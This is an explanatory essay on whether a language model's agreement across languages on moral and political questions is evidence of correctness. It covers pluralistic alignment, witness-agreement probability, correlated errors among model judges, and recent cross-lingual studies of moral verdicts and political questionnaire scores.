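Some AI researchers have tried to make pluralism a design goal. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could be pluralistic, and getting the same answer in different languages means something different in each.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. A tester would compare the sets of answers the model gives in each language. If the model presents both views on the teenager's messages in English but only one in Arabic, its Arabic answer is incomplete, unless there is good reason to use a different window for Arabic speakers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train even a single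 small model to answer this way.

Deciding which views belong in the window is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window could lead to false balance, in which a model presents an unreasonable view as a respectable alternative. A model that answered every question, including whether slavery is wrong, with "some people think so and others don't" would be perfectly consistent across languages.

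A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when told to, and its answer should depend on that perspective, not on the language of the request. If someone asks for a Catholic view of divorce, the model should give the same view in Polish and in English, and a different one when asked for a secular liberal view.

A model that gives stricter answers in Arabic may not be representing Arabic speakers, even if the language itself is treated as an instruction to do so. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can respond to a requested perspective without representing it faithfully. The stricter answers might come from a stereotype or from weak Arabic. To find out, the tester would have to compare them with what Arabic speakers think. Even a correct verdict may not be enough, because a model can reach it by applying the wrong values. In *Whose Alignment?*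 (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, models in one domain had similar accuracy although they differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. In the notation of *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, the goal is

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y is an answer, g is the population, and P_M and P_H are the probabilities that the model and the humans give that answer. Suppose 70% of adults in one country and 30% in another think parents may read the messages. If a model matched both populations perfectly and answered once for each, its answers would agree only 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Two answers for the same country would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A tester who expected perfect agreement would mark down a model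 that was doing exactly what its designers intended. What should survive translation is the distribution, so that a question about adults in Brazil gets about 70% "yes" in English if it gets 70% "yes" in Portuguese.

Testers can use the cross-lingual check without settling the philosophical dispute. If the prompt states the country, whose moral standards to apply and whether to give one view or several, universalists, relativists and pluralists can all expect the answer to be the same in every language. They will still disagree about whether that answer is right, and about what a model should do when users leave those details out, as most will.

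### When whole societies come to agree

Some universalists think that agreement between human cultures is evidence of moral truth. If they are right, agreement between a model's answers in different languages might be too.

Huemer argues that societies around the world have been converging on liberal values over the centuries. He uses "liberal" broadly, to mean recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Every country has outlawed slavery. There were no democracies by modern standards in 1800, and now about half the world's countries are democracies. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Attitudes to torture, conquest and votes for women have also become more liberal.

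Huemer thinks this has happened because liberal values are correct and people have some ability, however unreliable, to recognise moral truths. He doesn't think biological evolution can explain it. The United States ended its segregation laws in the 1960s, for example, and genes don't change that fast. Saying that "culture" changed doesn't explain much either, because we still need to know why so many cultures changed in the same direction, on so many issues, for so long.

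Huemer's own explanation relies on reformers who see slightly further than their neighbours. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but would not extend this to atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, others could go further. Huemer compares this with science, where cultures started with very different stories about the origin of the Earth and later converged on the same account.

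The convergence on liberal values may have a common cause unrelated to moral truth. Societies did not reach these values separately. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after the Second World War, and independence movements borrowed arguments and tactics from each other. Rich and powerful countries could also spread their values through trade, schools, films and sometimes force. If one culture dominated the others, their agreement might reflect only its influence.

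Rising wealth is another possible explanation. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that wealth changes values in predictable ways, and that this fits the evidence much better than the idea that the world is slowly learning moral truth. It also questions whether values have converged at all, since they can change everywhere without becoming any less varied.

Huemer partly answers the worry about influence. Most of us believe that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because experts in our society say so, and we would have believed something else in another century. We can still know the Earth's age, because the experts used a reliable method. A common cause therefore discredits a belief only if it doesn't tend to produce true beliefs.

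Realists would then have to show that the process behind liberal values was reliable. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* objects to a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Smith on the grounds that people's moral views can converge for reasons unrelated to rational argument. Realists therefore need separate evidence that those views converged for the right reasons. Helpful evidence would include societies that became more liberal without much outside pressure or new wealth, or people who changed their minds after hearing good arguments, even when doing so was to their disadvantage. Realists also have to explain the timing of moral change. People were arguing against slavery long before most countries abolished it, which suggests that recognising the injustice was not enough.

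Those who appeal to cultural dominance also have more to explain. Dominance can explain why a value spread, but not why the dominant countries held it in the first place. For most of history, powerful states admired conquest, and they could have gone on spreading that view. Colonised peoples also used the idea of equality against the empires that ruled them, which is hard to explain as simple deference to the powerful. A critic who points to wealth or education instead still needs to show that these changed people's values without making them better judges of right and wrong.

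An AI model's answers in different languages clearly have a common cause, because a single network produces them all. How much this weakens the evidence is a question of probability, but anyone who takes the model's agreement as a sign of moral truth has the same burden of proof as the realist, with less history to support the claim. Abolitionists had to win their argument country by country, against people who had reasons to resist, whereas a model can apply a view learned from English text when it answers in Hindi, without having persuaded any Hindi speakers.

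## How much should agreement raise our confidence?

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in more than three hundred societies. Some customs occurred together more often than chance would explain. Husbands who lived with their wives' families, for example, often had to avoid speaking to their in-laws. Tylor took this as evidence that the customs were causally connected. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent of each other. If some had taken their customs from a common source, he pointed out, they were "duplicate copies of the same original", and Tylor would be counting the same evidence several times.

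When societies are related or have been in contact, their agreement isn't fully independent evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. They can reduce it by choosing societies that have had little contact, or by estimating how closely the societies are related and adjusting for that. The problem is severe when one AI model is asked the same question in twenty languages, because a single network produces all twenty answers. Choosing unrelated languages doesn't remove that connection, so the tester has to work out how much evidence each extra language adds.

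### When witnesses agree

We can treat the model's answer in each language as the testimony of a witness. C. I. Lewis, who made the earlier comparison with witnesses in court, explained why even unreliable witnesses can be convincing when they agree. A liar could tell any of many stories, so several liars are unlikely to tell the same one by chance. But Lewis said this holds only if the witnesses have not copied each other or agreed on their story in advance, and if each report by itself makes the story at least slightly more likely.

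Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist, rejected the second condition. He thought that if enough independent witnesses agreed, the only explanation would be that they were telling the truth, even if no single report deserved any trust. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) proved that Lewis was right, at least on the usual definitions of independence and credibility.

The proof is short when two witnesses make the same claim, A. Call their reports E₁ and E₂. The reports are independent if, once we know whether A is true, one report tells us nothing more about the other. Their probabilities then multiply:

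P(E₁ and E₂ | A) / P(E₁ and E₂ | not A) = [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)]

Each of these fractions is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if A is false. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply the odds of A by this ratio to get the new odds. A witness with no credibility is equally likely to assert A whether it is true or false, so that witness's ratio is 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however many such witnesses agree.

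Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, illustrates this with a crime that has ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. Suppose each witness either tells the truth or accuses one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If only 10% of witnesses are truthful, the chance that a witness accuses Smith is 10% if he is guilty, and also 10% if he is innocent (90% × 1/9). Twenty independent accusations of Smith would therefore leave the probability of his guilt at 10%, because it is just as unlikely that twenty such unreliable witnesses would all tell the truth as that they would all lie and happen to pick Smith.

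If half the witnesses are truthful, one accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%, two raise it to 90% and three to almost 99%. Even if the witnesses lie 80% of the time, five independent accusations would make Smith more than 85% likely to be guilty.

These results depend on there being ten suspects. When the only possible verdicts are "permissible" and "impermissible", there is only one way to be wrong, so any two wrong answers match. A witness who is right half the time then provides no evidence. Matching answers about the maximum prison sentence for an offence are therefore better evidence than matching answers about whether it is an offence. Reducing a model's answers to yes or no makes them easier to compare, but it also makes a match weaker evidence.

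Olsson says that independent reports should each be directly influenced only by the fact they report. A witness who just repeats another's statement adds nothing. Partial dependence reduces the value of agreement without removing it, and a multilingual model's answers in different languages presumably depend partly on one another.

Michael Huemer published a first version of the proof in 1997 but later decided that it was mistaken. According to *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he came to think that the conditions for independence and for lacking credibility should be different. Under his new conditions, agreement between witnesses can raise the probability of a claim even when their individual reports have no credibility of their own, but nobody has shown that it must.

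Roche accepts the theorem but argues that it doesn't refute coherentism. Coherentists think that beliefs can be justified only by other beliefs. They must therefore deny that a belief can be justified on its own, but they can accept that it can be credible on its own, because credibility in this sense is only a matter of probability. Roche adapts BonJour's example of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance and believes that the President is in New York. Norman's belief makes it more likely that the President is there, so the belief is credible. But if Norman has no evidence of his power or of where the President is, a coherentist can still call his belief unjustified.

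Roche also thinks BonJour had a weaker sense of lacking credibility in mind, in which a witness's report is no more likely to be true than false. In the crime example, a witness who is right half the time fits that description, but their report still raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%. On this reading, BonJour and Lewis don't contradict each other.

Someone testing an AI model needs to know whether to rely on Norman, not whether he is justified. Whether to rely on him depends on how often he has been right before, and we can't learn that from how well his beliefs fit together.

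### A worked example

Suppose a model answers in English that a landlord may not evict a tenant who is one month behind with the rent. Based on its record on similar questions, we give this answer a 70% chance of being right. We then ask the question in nine other languages and get the same answer each time. How confident should we be now?

How much agreement should raise our confidence depends on how likely the nine matches were if the English answer was wrong. If errors are independent and the model is right 70% of the time in each language, the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,050. This raises the odds that the English answer is right from 2.3 to about 4,800, and our confidence from 70% to more than 99.9%.

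Now suppose the model usually repeats its English answer in other languages, whether or not that answer is right, so that all nine languages match 95% of the time when the English answer is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. A match is then nearly as likely either way, so our confidence rises only to 71%.

In a third case, half the model's English errors are shared in this way and the rest are specific to English. Nine independent answers would almost never all repeat an error specific to English, so the chance of nine matches when the English answer is wrong falls from 90% to about 45%. Our confidence in the English answer rises to about 83%.

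| Errors | Nine matches if English is right | Nine matches if English is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 0.002% | 2,050 | Over 99.9% |
| Half shared | 95% | 45% | 2.1 | 83% |
| Shared | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 71% |

Suppose that when the model's English answer is right, it gives the same answer in all nine languages 95% of the time. For this agreement to raise our confidence in the answer to 99%, the model would have to repeat its English errors in all nine languages only about 2% of the time.

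When languages share errors, a mismatch should change our confidence more than a match. In the last row of the table, at least one language differs from English 5% of the time when the English answer is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Finding a difference would therefore lower our confidence from 70% to 54%, while finding none would raise it only to 71%.

Testers can learn something about which row applies without an answer key. If a model were right 70% of the time in each of ten languages, with independent errors, all ten answers would match on only about 3% of yes-or-no questions. Some current models give the same answer across languages far more often than that. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put political votes to models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time. If such questions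 had right answers and the model's errors were independent, it would have to be right about 99.5% of the time in each language to agree that often. Anyone who doubts that the model is that accurate should conclude that its errors are mostly shared across languages.

Bayes' theorem also sets a limit on how much a match can tell us:

P(right | match) ≤ P(right) / P(match)

If a model is right on 70% of questions and its answers match across languages on 97.9%, at most about 71.5% of its matching answers can be right, whatever the pattern of its errors. The more often a model's answers match, the less a match can raise our confidence in any one answer.

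### How many votes is a language worth?

Another way to measure this is the effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes would carry as much statistical information as a set of correlated ones. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these scores have the same variance, σ², in every language, and the same correlation, ρ, between any two languages. The variance of the average over n languages is then

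(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. Correlation multiplies it by the term in square brackets, so n correlated votes give the same variance as

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones.

| Number of languages | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
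| 20 | 20 | 4.17 | 1.90 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Upper limit (1/ρ) | None | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.8, twenty languages count as about 1.2 independent votes, and adding more can never raise that above 1.25. Most of the benefit comes from the first few languages. Going from twenty to a hundred would take five times as much work and add almost nothing.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly can add little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by one model carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123.

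The effective number of votes measures how much information we lose to correlation. It does not measure a bias common to all the votes, such as the shared error of −3 in the earlier table of scores. A constant error does not affect the correlation, so if the model's other errors were independent, twenty languages would still count as twenty full votes.

A bias that affects only some questions raises the correlation between errors in different languages. But to calculate that correlation, we have to know which answers are wrong. So a tester can compare languages without reference answers, but needs them for at least a sample of questions to find out how much agreement should raise our confidence.

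### Errors that different models share

Most recent measurements compare different models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models acting as judges, which choose the better of two responses to a prompt. They created ten judges from five open models, each with two prompt styles, and compared the judges' choices with trusted labels on 1,133 pairs of responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

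More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three count as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

On 400 pairs that both panels judged, the three judges' majority vote was still right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten open judges (counting ties as wrong). Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. A few accurate judges can be right more often than many poor judges whose mistakes differ, even if the accurate judges make their rare mistakes together.

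Their study also shows that correlated votes can mislead statisticians. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a test that treated every vote as separate evidence found one system significantly better than another, while a test that counted each pair of responses once did not. Similarly, someone who asks 100 questions in twenty languages should not treat the results as 2,000 independent observations.

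In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve problems separately. Their unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on a standard set of maths problems, but only 77% of the time on graduate-level science questions. The grading software marked the models' unanimous answer wrong on six of the 198 science questions, but two of those six answers were correct.

In the other four cases, the models had all followed the same convention or made the same assumption. For example, one question asked for the energy involved in forming a compound. All four models gave it per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram. Maths errors are often slips, so different models reach different wrong answers, whereas a shared convention leads them all to the same wrong answer. Moral and legal judgments depend heavily on convention, so the science result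 is probably a better guide to them than the maths result.

The clearest legal evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although each question had three wrong options. Flawed questions explain some of this. Several of the hardest depended on a document missing from the prompt, and one offered the answer "thirty percent (10%)". But Manrique and colleagues think shared misconceptions caused most of the overlap.

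A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, most of them would be right on about 98% of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

A wrong majority can also arise when the votes have no influence on each other. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied repeated answers from one model. If a model has a 70% chance of choosing a particular wrong option each time, independent attempts will usually produce a wrong majority. The researchers called this part of the agreement mechanical and estimated it by simulating independent answers from a model with fixed preferences on each question.

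The researchers reused the GPT-4.1 answers that Ding had analysed. The mechanical part made up 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on multiple-choice science questions, and 59% to 78% on competition maths. In five open models, it made up practically all of that agreement. Mechanical agreement can still be a shared error, so these figures aren't reassuring. The researchers note that they can't determine with their method whether the fixed preference comes from a bias in training. If it does, the model may well have the same preference in other languages.

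### Errors that one model shares across languages

None of these four studies compares one model's errors in different languages. Those errors might be more correlated than the errors of separate models, because the same network makes them all. Liu found a correlation of 0.47 between models from different companies, 0.52 between related models from the same company and 0.68 between repeated answers from a single model. If the correlation between languages were also 0.68, any number of languages would count as at most 1.5 independent votes. But a model may also make errors specific to its weaker languages, which would lower the correlation.

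A direct measurement would involve asking one model questions with known answers in several languages, marking each answer right or wrong, and correlating the errors across languages. It should also record when the model gives the same wrong answer in two languages, which *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) calls negative transfer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) sorts pairs of answers into both correct, one correct and both incorrect, so that greater consistency isn't mistaken for greater accuracy or the reverse.

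In the finance experiment described earlier, most of the consistent errors in the translation test were the same wrong answer in every version. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) explains that a model could learn a correct answer separately from its English and Chinese text, but is much less likely to learn the same mistake twice unless both sets of text contain it. A repeated mistake is therefore a sign that the model is using one source for both languages.

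Other studies give partial evidence that errors in different languages overlap, but not completely. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 small models translated maths and general-knowledge questions. Questions that were hard in one language tended to be hard in others, and the average rank correlation was about 0.5. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian on the maths questions, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. These figures compare how hard the questions are for models in general, so they can't be used as ρ for any one model. They suggest that a tester gets more independent information by adding Telugu to French than by adding Russian to German.

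*MultiLoKo* (2025) tested knowledge of local facts in 31 languages. Even for the best models, the overlap between the questions they answered correctly in different languages was less than 50%. A model might well recall a town's history only in the language in which it learned that history. General moral attitudes could carry over between languages more easily, since they appear in all kinds of text.

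If a model makes different errors in different languages, combining its judgments across languages should help, but Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, got mixed results. They asked a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, in several languages whether proposed answers were correct. On one test set, the chance that at least one judgment was right rose more when they added languages than when they repeated the question in one language. They see this as evidence that different languages can provide complementary information, but it is weak evidence because the judgments were yes or no, and several random guesses would probably include a right one.

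Majority voting across languages is a harder test, and it gave poor results. On causal reasoning, the vote was right 49% of the time, compared with 59% for the model's ordinary judgments. On one test of common sense, the vote was right 50% of the time, compared with 67%. Half the proposed answers were correct, so these votes were no better than guessing. On the other four test sets, voting helped by about one percentage point. The model had translated the questions itself, so its translations may have caused some of the errors.

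Agreement across languages can be nearly worthless as evidence if the model performs poorly in one of them. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) measured how judgments of general-knowledge answers changed between English and other languages. In low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, 10.5% of all judgments changed from correct to incorrect and 1.4% changed from incorrect to correct.

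What a match is worth here depends on how often the English judgments were wrong. The calculation is simple because each judgment either accepts or rejects an answer:

| English judgments that were wrong | Correct English judgments repeated | Incorrect English judgments repeated | Likelihood ratio of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 72% | 1.24 |
| 10% | 88% | 86% | 1.03 |
| 20% | 87% | 93% | 0.93 |

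If 10% of the English judgments were wrong, a match in a low-resource language would be almost no evidence of whether the English judgment was right. If 20% were wrong, a match would be slight evidence that the English judgment was wrong, because the model would be more likely to repeat an error than a correct judgment.

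## How far do current models agree across languages on moral and political questions?

Some current models almost never change their political answers between languages, while others change them on half the questions. Moral verdicts also vary a good deal, at least among open models.

### Moral verdicts in six languages

In the 2026 revision of their study, Farid and colleagues tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two of their four datasets have labels from English speakers, and one has labels from Chinese annotators. The fourth, UniMoral, has separate labels from speakers of each of the six languages.

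On the questions labelled by English speakers, the models' verdicts in English differed from their verdicts in Spanish on 18% of items, in Russian on 20% and in Chinese on 21%. Verdicts in Arabic and Hindi differed from those in English more often. On the Chinese questions, Chinese and English were the closest pair, differing on 18% of items. On UniMoral, English, Spanish and Russian differed from one another on only 9% to 13%. If half of all verdicts were "permissible", 80% agreement between two languages would give a kappa of about 0.6. That is well above chance, but someone who switched languages would still get the opposite verdict on one question in five.

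The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had another model judge how strongly the explanations of the best-scoring model, Qwen-3.5-27B, drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on overall well-being, had the largest share in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, at 38% to 56%. Deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, came first only in Hindi, with 38%.

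Some of this similarity probably comes from the test, because many of the prompts told the model which kind of ethical reasoning to use. Using the same ethical theory also doesn't guarantee the same verdict. Two utilitarians can disagree about whether a particular lie is wrong because they disagree about whether it will hurt anyone.

A model's verdicts might differ between languages because it has learned something about how each language's speakers live. For example, people who live with corrupt courts might be more forgiving of someone who settles a dispute outside court. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested this idea in nine languages with 24 short stories. In 15 of them, the right response could depend on how well institutions work, and in the other nine it should not. The models' ratings varied between languages by about the same amount in both groups.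 A test with so few stories could miss a modest effect, but the result gives no sign that experience of institutions explains the differences.

### What a score against native labels measures

The models' average weighted F1 score on UniMoral was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. F1 runs from 0 to 1. For each possible answer, it combines how often a model is right when it gives that answer with how many of the cases where that answer is correct the model finds. Weighted F1 averages these scores, giving more weight to the more common correct answers.

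Kumar and Jurgens (2025), who introduced UniMoral in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, showed each scenario to three crowd workers per language and asked which of two actions they would choose. The Hindi score reflects how often a model, asked in Hindi, picks the action that at least two of the three Hindi-speaking workers picked. Scores like this don't measure agreement between languages, because the labels change with the language. A model that always chose the same action in English and Hindi would be marked wrong in one language wherever the two groups' majorities differed.

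Something like this seems to have happened with Russian. The models' English and Russian verdicts differed on at most 13% of the scenarios, yet their F1 scores were 0.18 apart. F1 isn't quite the same as accuracy, but so few differences could hardly have produced such a large gap if the labels had been identical in both languages. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the workers, or from answers the researchers couldn't read.

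Three people are also a small sample of a language's speakers. Suppose 60% of Hindi speakers would report a friend's theft. The majority of three randomly chosen speakers would favour reporting it only about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If a model always gave the view of most Hindi speakers, its answer would differ from the label on about a third of questions this divided.

The very low Hindi scores seem more likely to come from unreadable answers or a mix-up between the two options than from a clash of values. Kumar and Jurgens found that people's choices split almost equally between the two actions, so guessing at random would score about 0.5 and always choosing the first action about 0.33. The Hindi average was only 0.32, and two models scored 0.13. Even a model that knew nothing about Hindi speakers' values should do better than 0.13 by guessing. Two Llama models scored 0.79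 and 0.70 in Hindi, close to their 0.77 and 0.72 in English.

Kumar and Jurgens wrote UniMoral's scenarios in English, mostly by having a language model generate variations on dilemmas from psychology tests or rephrase Reddit posts. They then translated the scenarios by machine and checked the results by hand, so only the workers' judgments are native to each language. Farid and colleagues describe the scenarios as native too and treat UniMoral as free of translation effects, but translation could still explain some of the differences.

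The claim that English does best regardless of where the labels come from also needs qualifying. According to the paper's text, Russian did best on the Chinese dataset, with 0.51, but averaging the scores listed for each model puts English slightly ahead, at 0.52. The order hardly matters, because both scores are about what random guessing would achieve on evenly split labels.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

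Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and they don't always do so in the language of the question. Li and colleagues gave nine models each dilemma in English and in Chinese, and told them to reason in English or in Chinese, which made four combinations. The dilemmas were the 847 Reddit quarrels and 1,048 others adapted from a Chinese collection. In each, the model had to decide whether the narrator was at fault.

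An invented example shows what a simpler test can miss. Suppose a model scores the narrator's blame from 0 to 10 and says "at fault" above 5. Reading the story in Chinese adds 2 points and reasoning in Chinese takes 2 away:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 6 (at fault) | 4 (not at fault) |
| Story in Chinese | 8 (at fault) | 6 (at fault) |

If the model reasons in whatever language the user writes, a tester who compares an English prompt with a Chinese one gets a score of 6 both times and concludes that language makes no difference. If the model always reasons in English, the tester gets scores of 6 and 8, but the same verdict. Neither comparison includes an English prompt with Chinese reasoning, the combination in which the model clears the narrator.

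In the real experiment, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of "at fault" verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same, at 6.9 and 3.3. Models were generally more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

These averages understate how often the models' verdicts changed with the language. If changing the language clears 12 narrators out of 100 and condemns 8 others, the share of "at fault" verdicts moves by only 4 points, but 20 verdicts have changed. For each of the nine models, Li and colleagues report the highest flip rate on either dataset. These rates ranged from 16.2% for GLM-4.6 to 36.5% for Ernie-4.5-21B, several times the average shifts.

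On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. But changing the reasoning language shifted the overall share twice as much, because its flips went more consistently in one direction.

Li and colleagues also report that 44% of the models, or four out of nine, had a hidden dependence on context (Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B). In these models, the story and the reasoning caused similar numbers of flips on the Reddit dilemmas, but the story caused clearly more on the Chinese dilemmas, so a tester who used only the Reddit dilemmas would have missed the dependence. The percentage depends on the threshold used. Li and colleagues counted a model as balanced if its ratio of reasoning flips to story flips was between 0.8 and 1.2, and GLM-4.6 fell out of that range by going from 0.84 on the Reddit dilemmas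 to 0.73 on the Chinese ones. They call their thresholds illustrative.

Some models also did not follow the instruction about which language to reason in. Models nearly always switched from English to Chinese when told to, but compliance with the instruction to switch from Chinese to English ranged from 0% to 97%. When the researchers kept only the models that mostly complied, the reasoning language still had the larger effect on the Chinese dilemmas, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

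Like Farid and colleagues, they found that the models' priorities changed less than their verdicts. They estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness influenced each model's verdicts, and the considerations ranked in much the same order in all four combinations (an average rank correlation of 0.88). The main change was in how harshly each model judged. A small change in severity can flip many borderline cases without affecting clear ones, so a model can have stable priorities and still give two users opposite advice.

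### Political scores and ordinary noise

Political questionnaires give a model a position on a scale instead of a set of verdicts. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, October 2026) compares five models in English, Spanish and French. It uses the Political Compass, 62 statements that place people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each axis runs from −10 to +10.

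Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran the questionnaire four times in each language, so they could measure how much scores vary between runs, which Li and colleagues could not do with single runs. The table gives the change in score from English to French, with its standard deviation across the four runs in brackets. Positive numbers mean the French answers were further right or more authoritarian.

| Model | Economic axis | Social axis |
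|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.78 (1.09) | +4.18 (0.57) |
| GPT-4o | −0.94 (0.78) | −2.41 (0.27) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.72 (0.44) | −0.83 (0.52) |
| Qwen-2.5 | +0.31 (0.30) | −0.63 (0.39) |
| Mistral Large | −1.31 (0.32) | −2.04 (0.38) |

Several of these changes are far too large to be ordinary noise, but they have no common direction. Switching from English to French moved GPT-3.5 towards the authoritarian right and GPT-5.2 towards the libertarian left. From English to Spanish, GPT-3.5 moved 2.1 points to the right on the economic axis and Mistral Large moved 1.7 points to the left. All the models stayed on the economic left in every language, and only GPT-3.5 in French moved out of the libertarian half of the social axis. But four or five of the ten pairs of models were in a different order in Spanish or French than in English, depending on the language and axis, though some of those pairs were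 almost tied to begin with.

Bad translation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the shifts between languages. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with new machine translations, twelve of the thirteen clearest shifts kept their direction and stayed clear. Wording mattered more. When they reworded the questionnaires by machine-translating them into German and back, GPT-3.5's 2.1-point move to the right in Spanish disappeared. Rewording the English version alone moved four models' economic scores by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, as much as many of the changes between languages. A one-point difference between English and French could therefore come from wording rather than language.

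A model can also get the same overall score in two languages when its answers differ, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Qwen-2.5 had exactly the same economic score in English and Spanish. To see how far each difference between languages depended on particular questions, the researchers recalculated it thousands of times on random resamples of the questionnaire. For Qwen-2.5, the results mostly fell between −0.69 and +0.69. If its answer to every economic question had scored the same in both languages, all of these results would have been zero, so some of its answers must have differed.

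Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the same questionnaire to eight open models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. Language, instruction wording and answer format all significantly affected the scores. The researchers interpreted the differences between languages as measurement drift rather than distinct cultural reasoning.

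They also point out that a score near the centre may not reflect a moderate opinion. In their set-up, a model that answers at random scores close to zero on both axes in every language, so a model that hardly understood the questions could seem to hold the same centrist views in all 14.

### Do more capable models agree more?

Researchers also found differences between languages in earlier models. Li and colleagues cite work by Hämmerl and others, first released in 2022, which argued that multilingual models may reflect moral norms dominated by English. They also cite a multilingual study, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, that found systematic shifts between languages on trolley problems, dilemmas about whom a runaway vehicle should hit. Models have become much more capable since, so these differences might be shrinking.

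The best evidence that current models agree across languages comes from *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. The study gave leading models the Swiss government's official summaries of 48 national referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and asked them to vote yes or no. The second column of the table gives the share of referendums on which a model voted the same way in all four languages.

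| Model | Same vote in all four | Yes votes, lowest to highest language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46–48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 46–50% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45–52% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6–17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54–60% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 40–54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 54–94% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17–82% |

GPT-5.4 changed its vote on only one referendum and Claude Opus 4.6 on three. These rates of agreement are higher than any the moral studies found, even though they cover four languages instead of two. But being a flagship model does not ensure agreement, since all eight models were their developers' flagships and the two least consistent changed their votes on nearly half the referendums or more.

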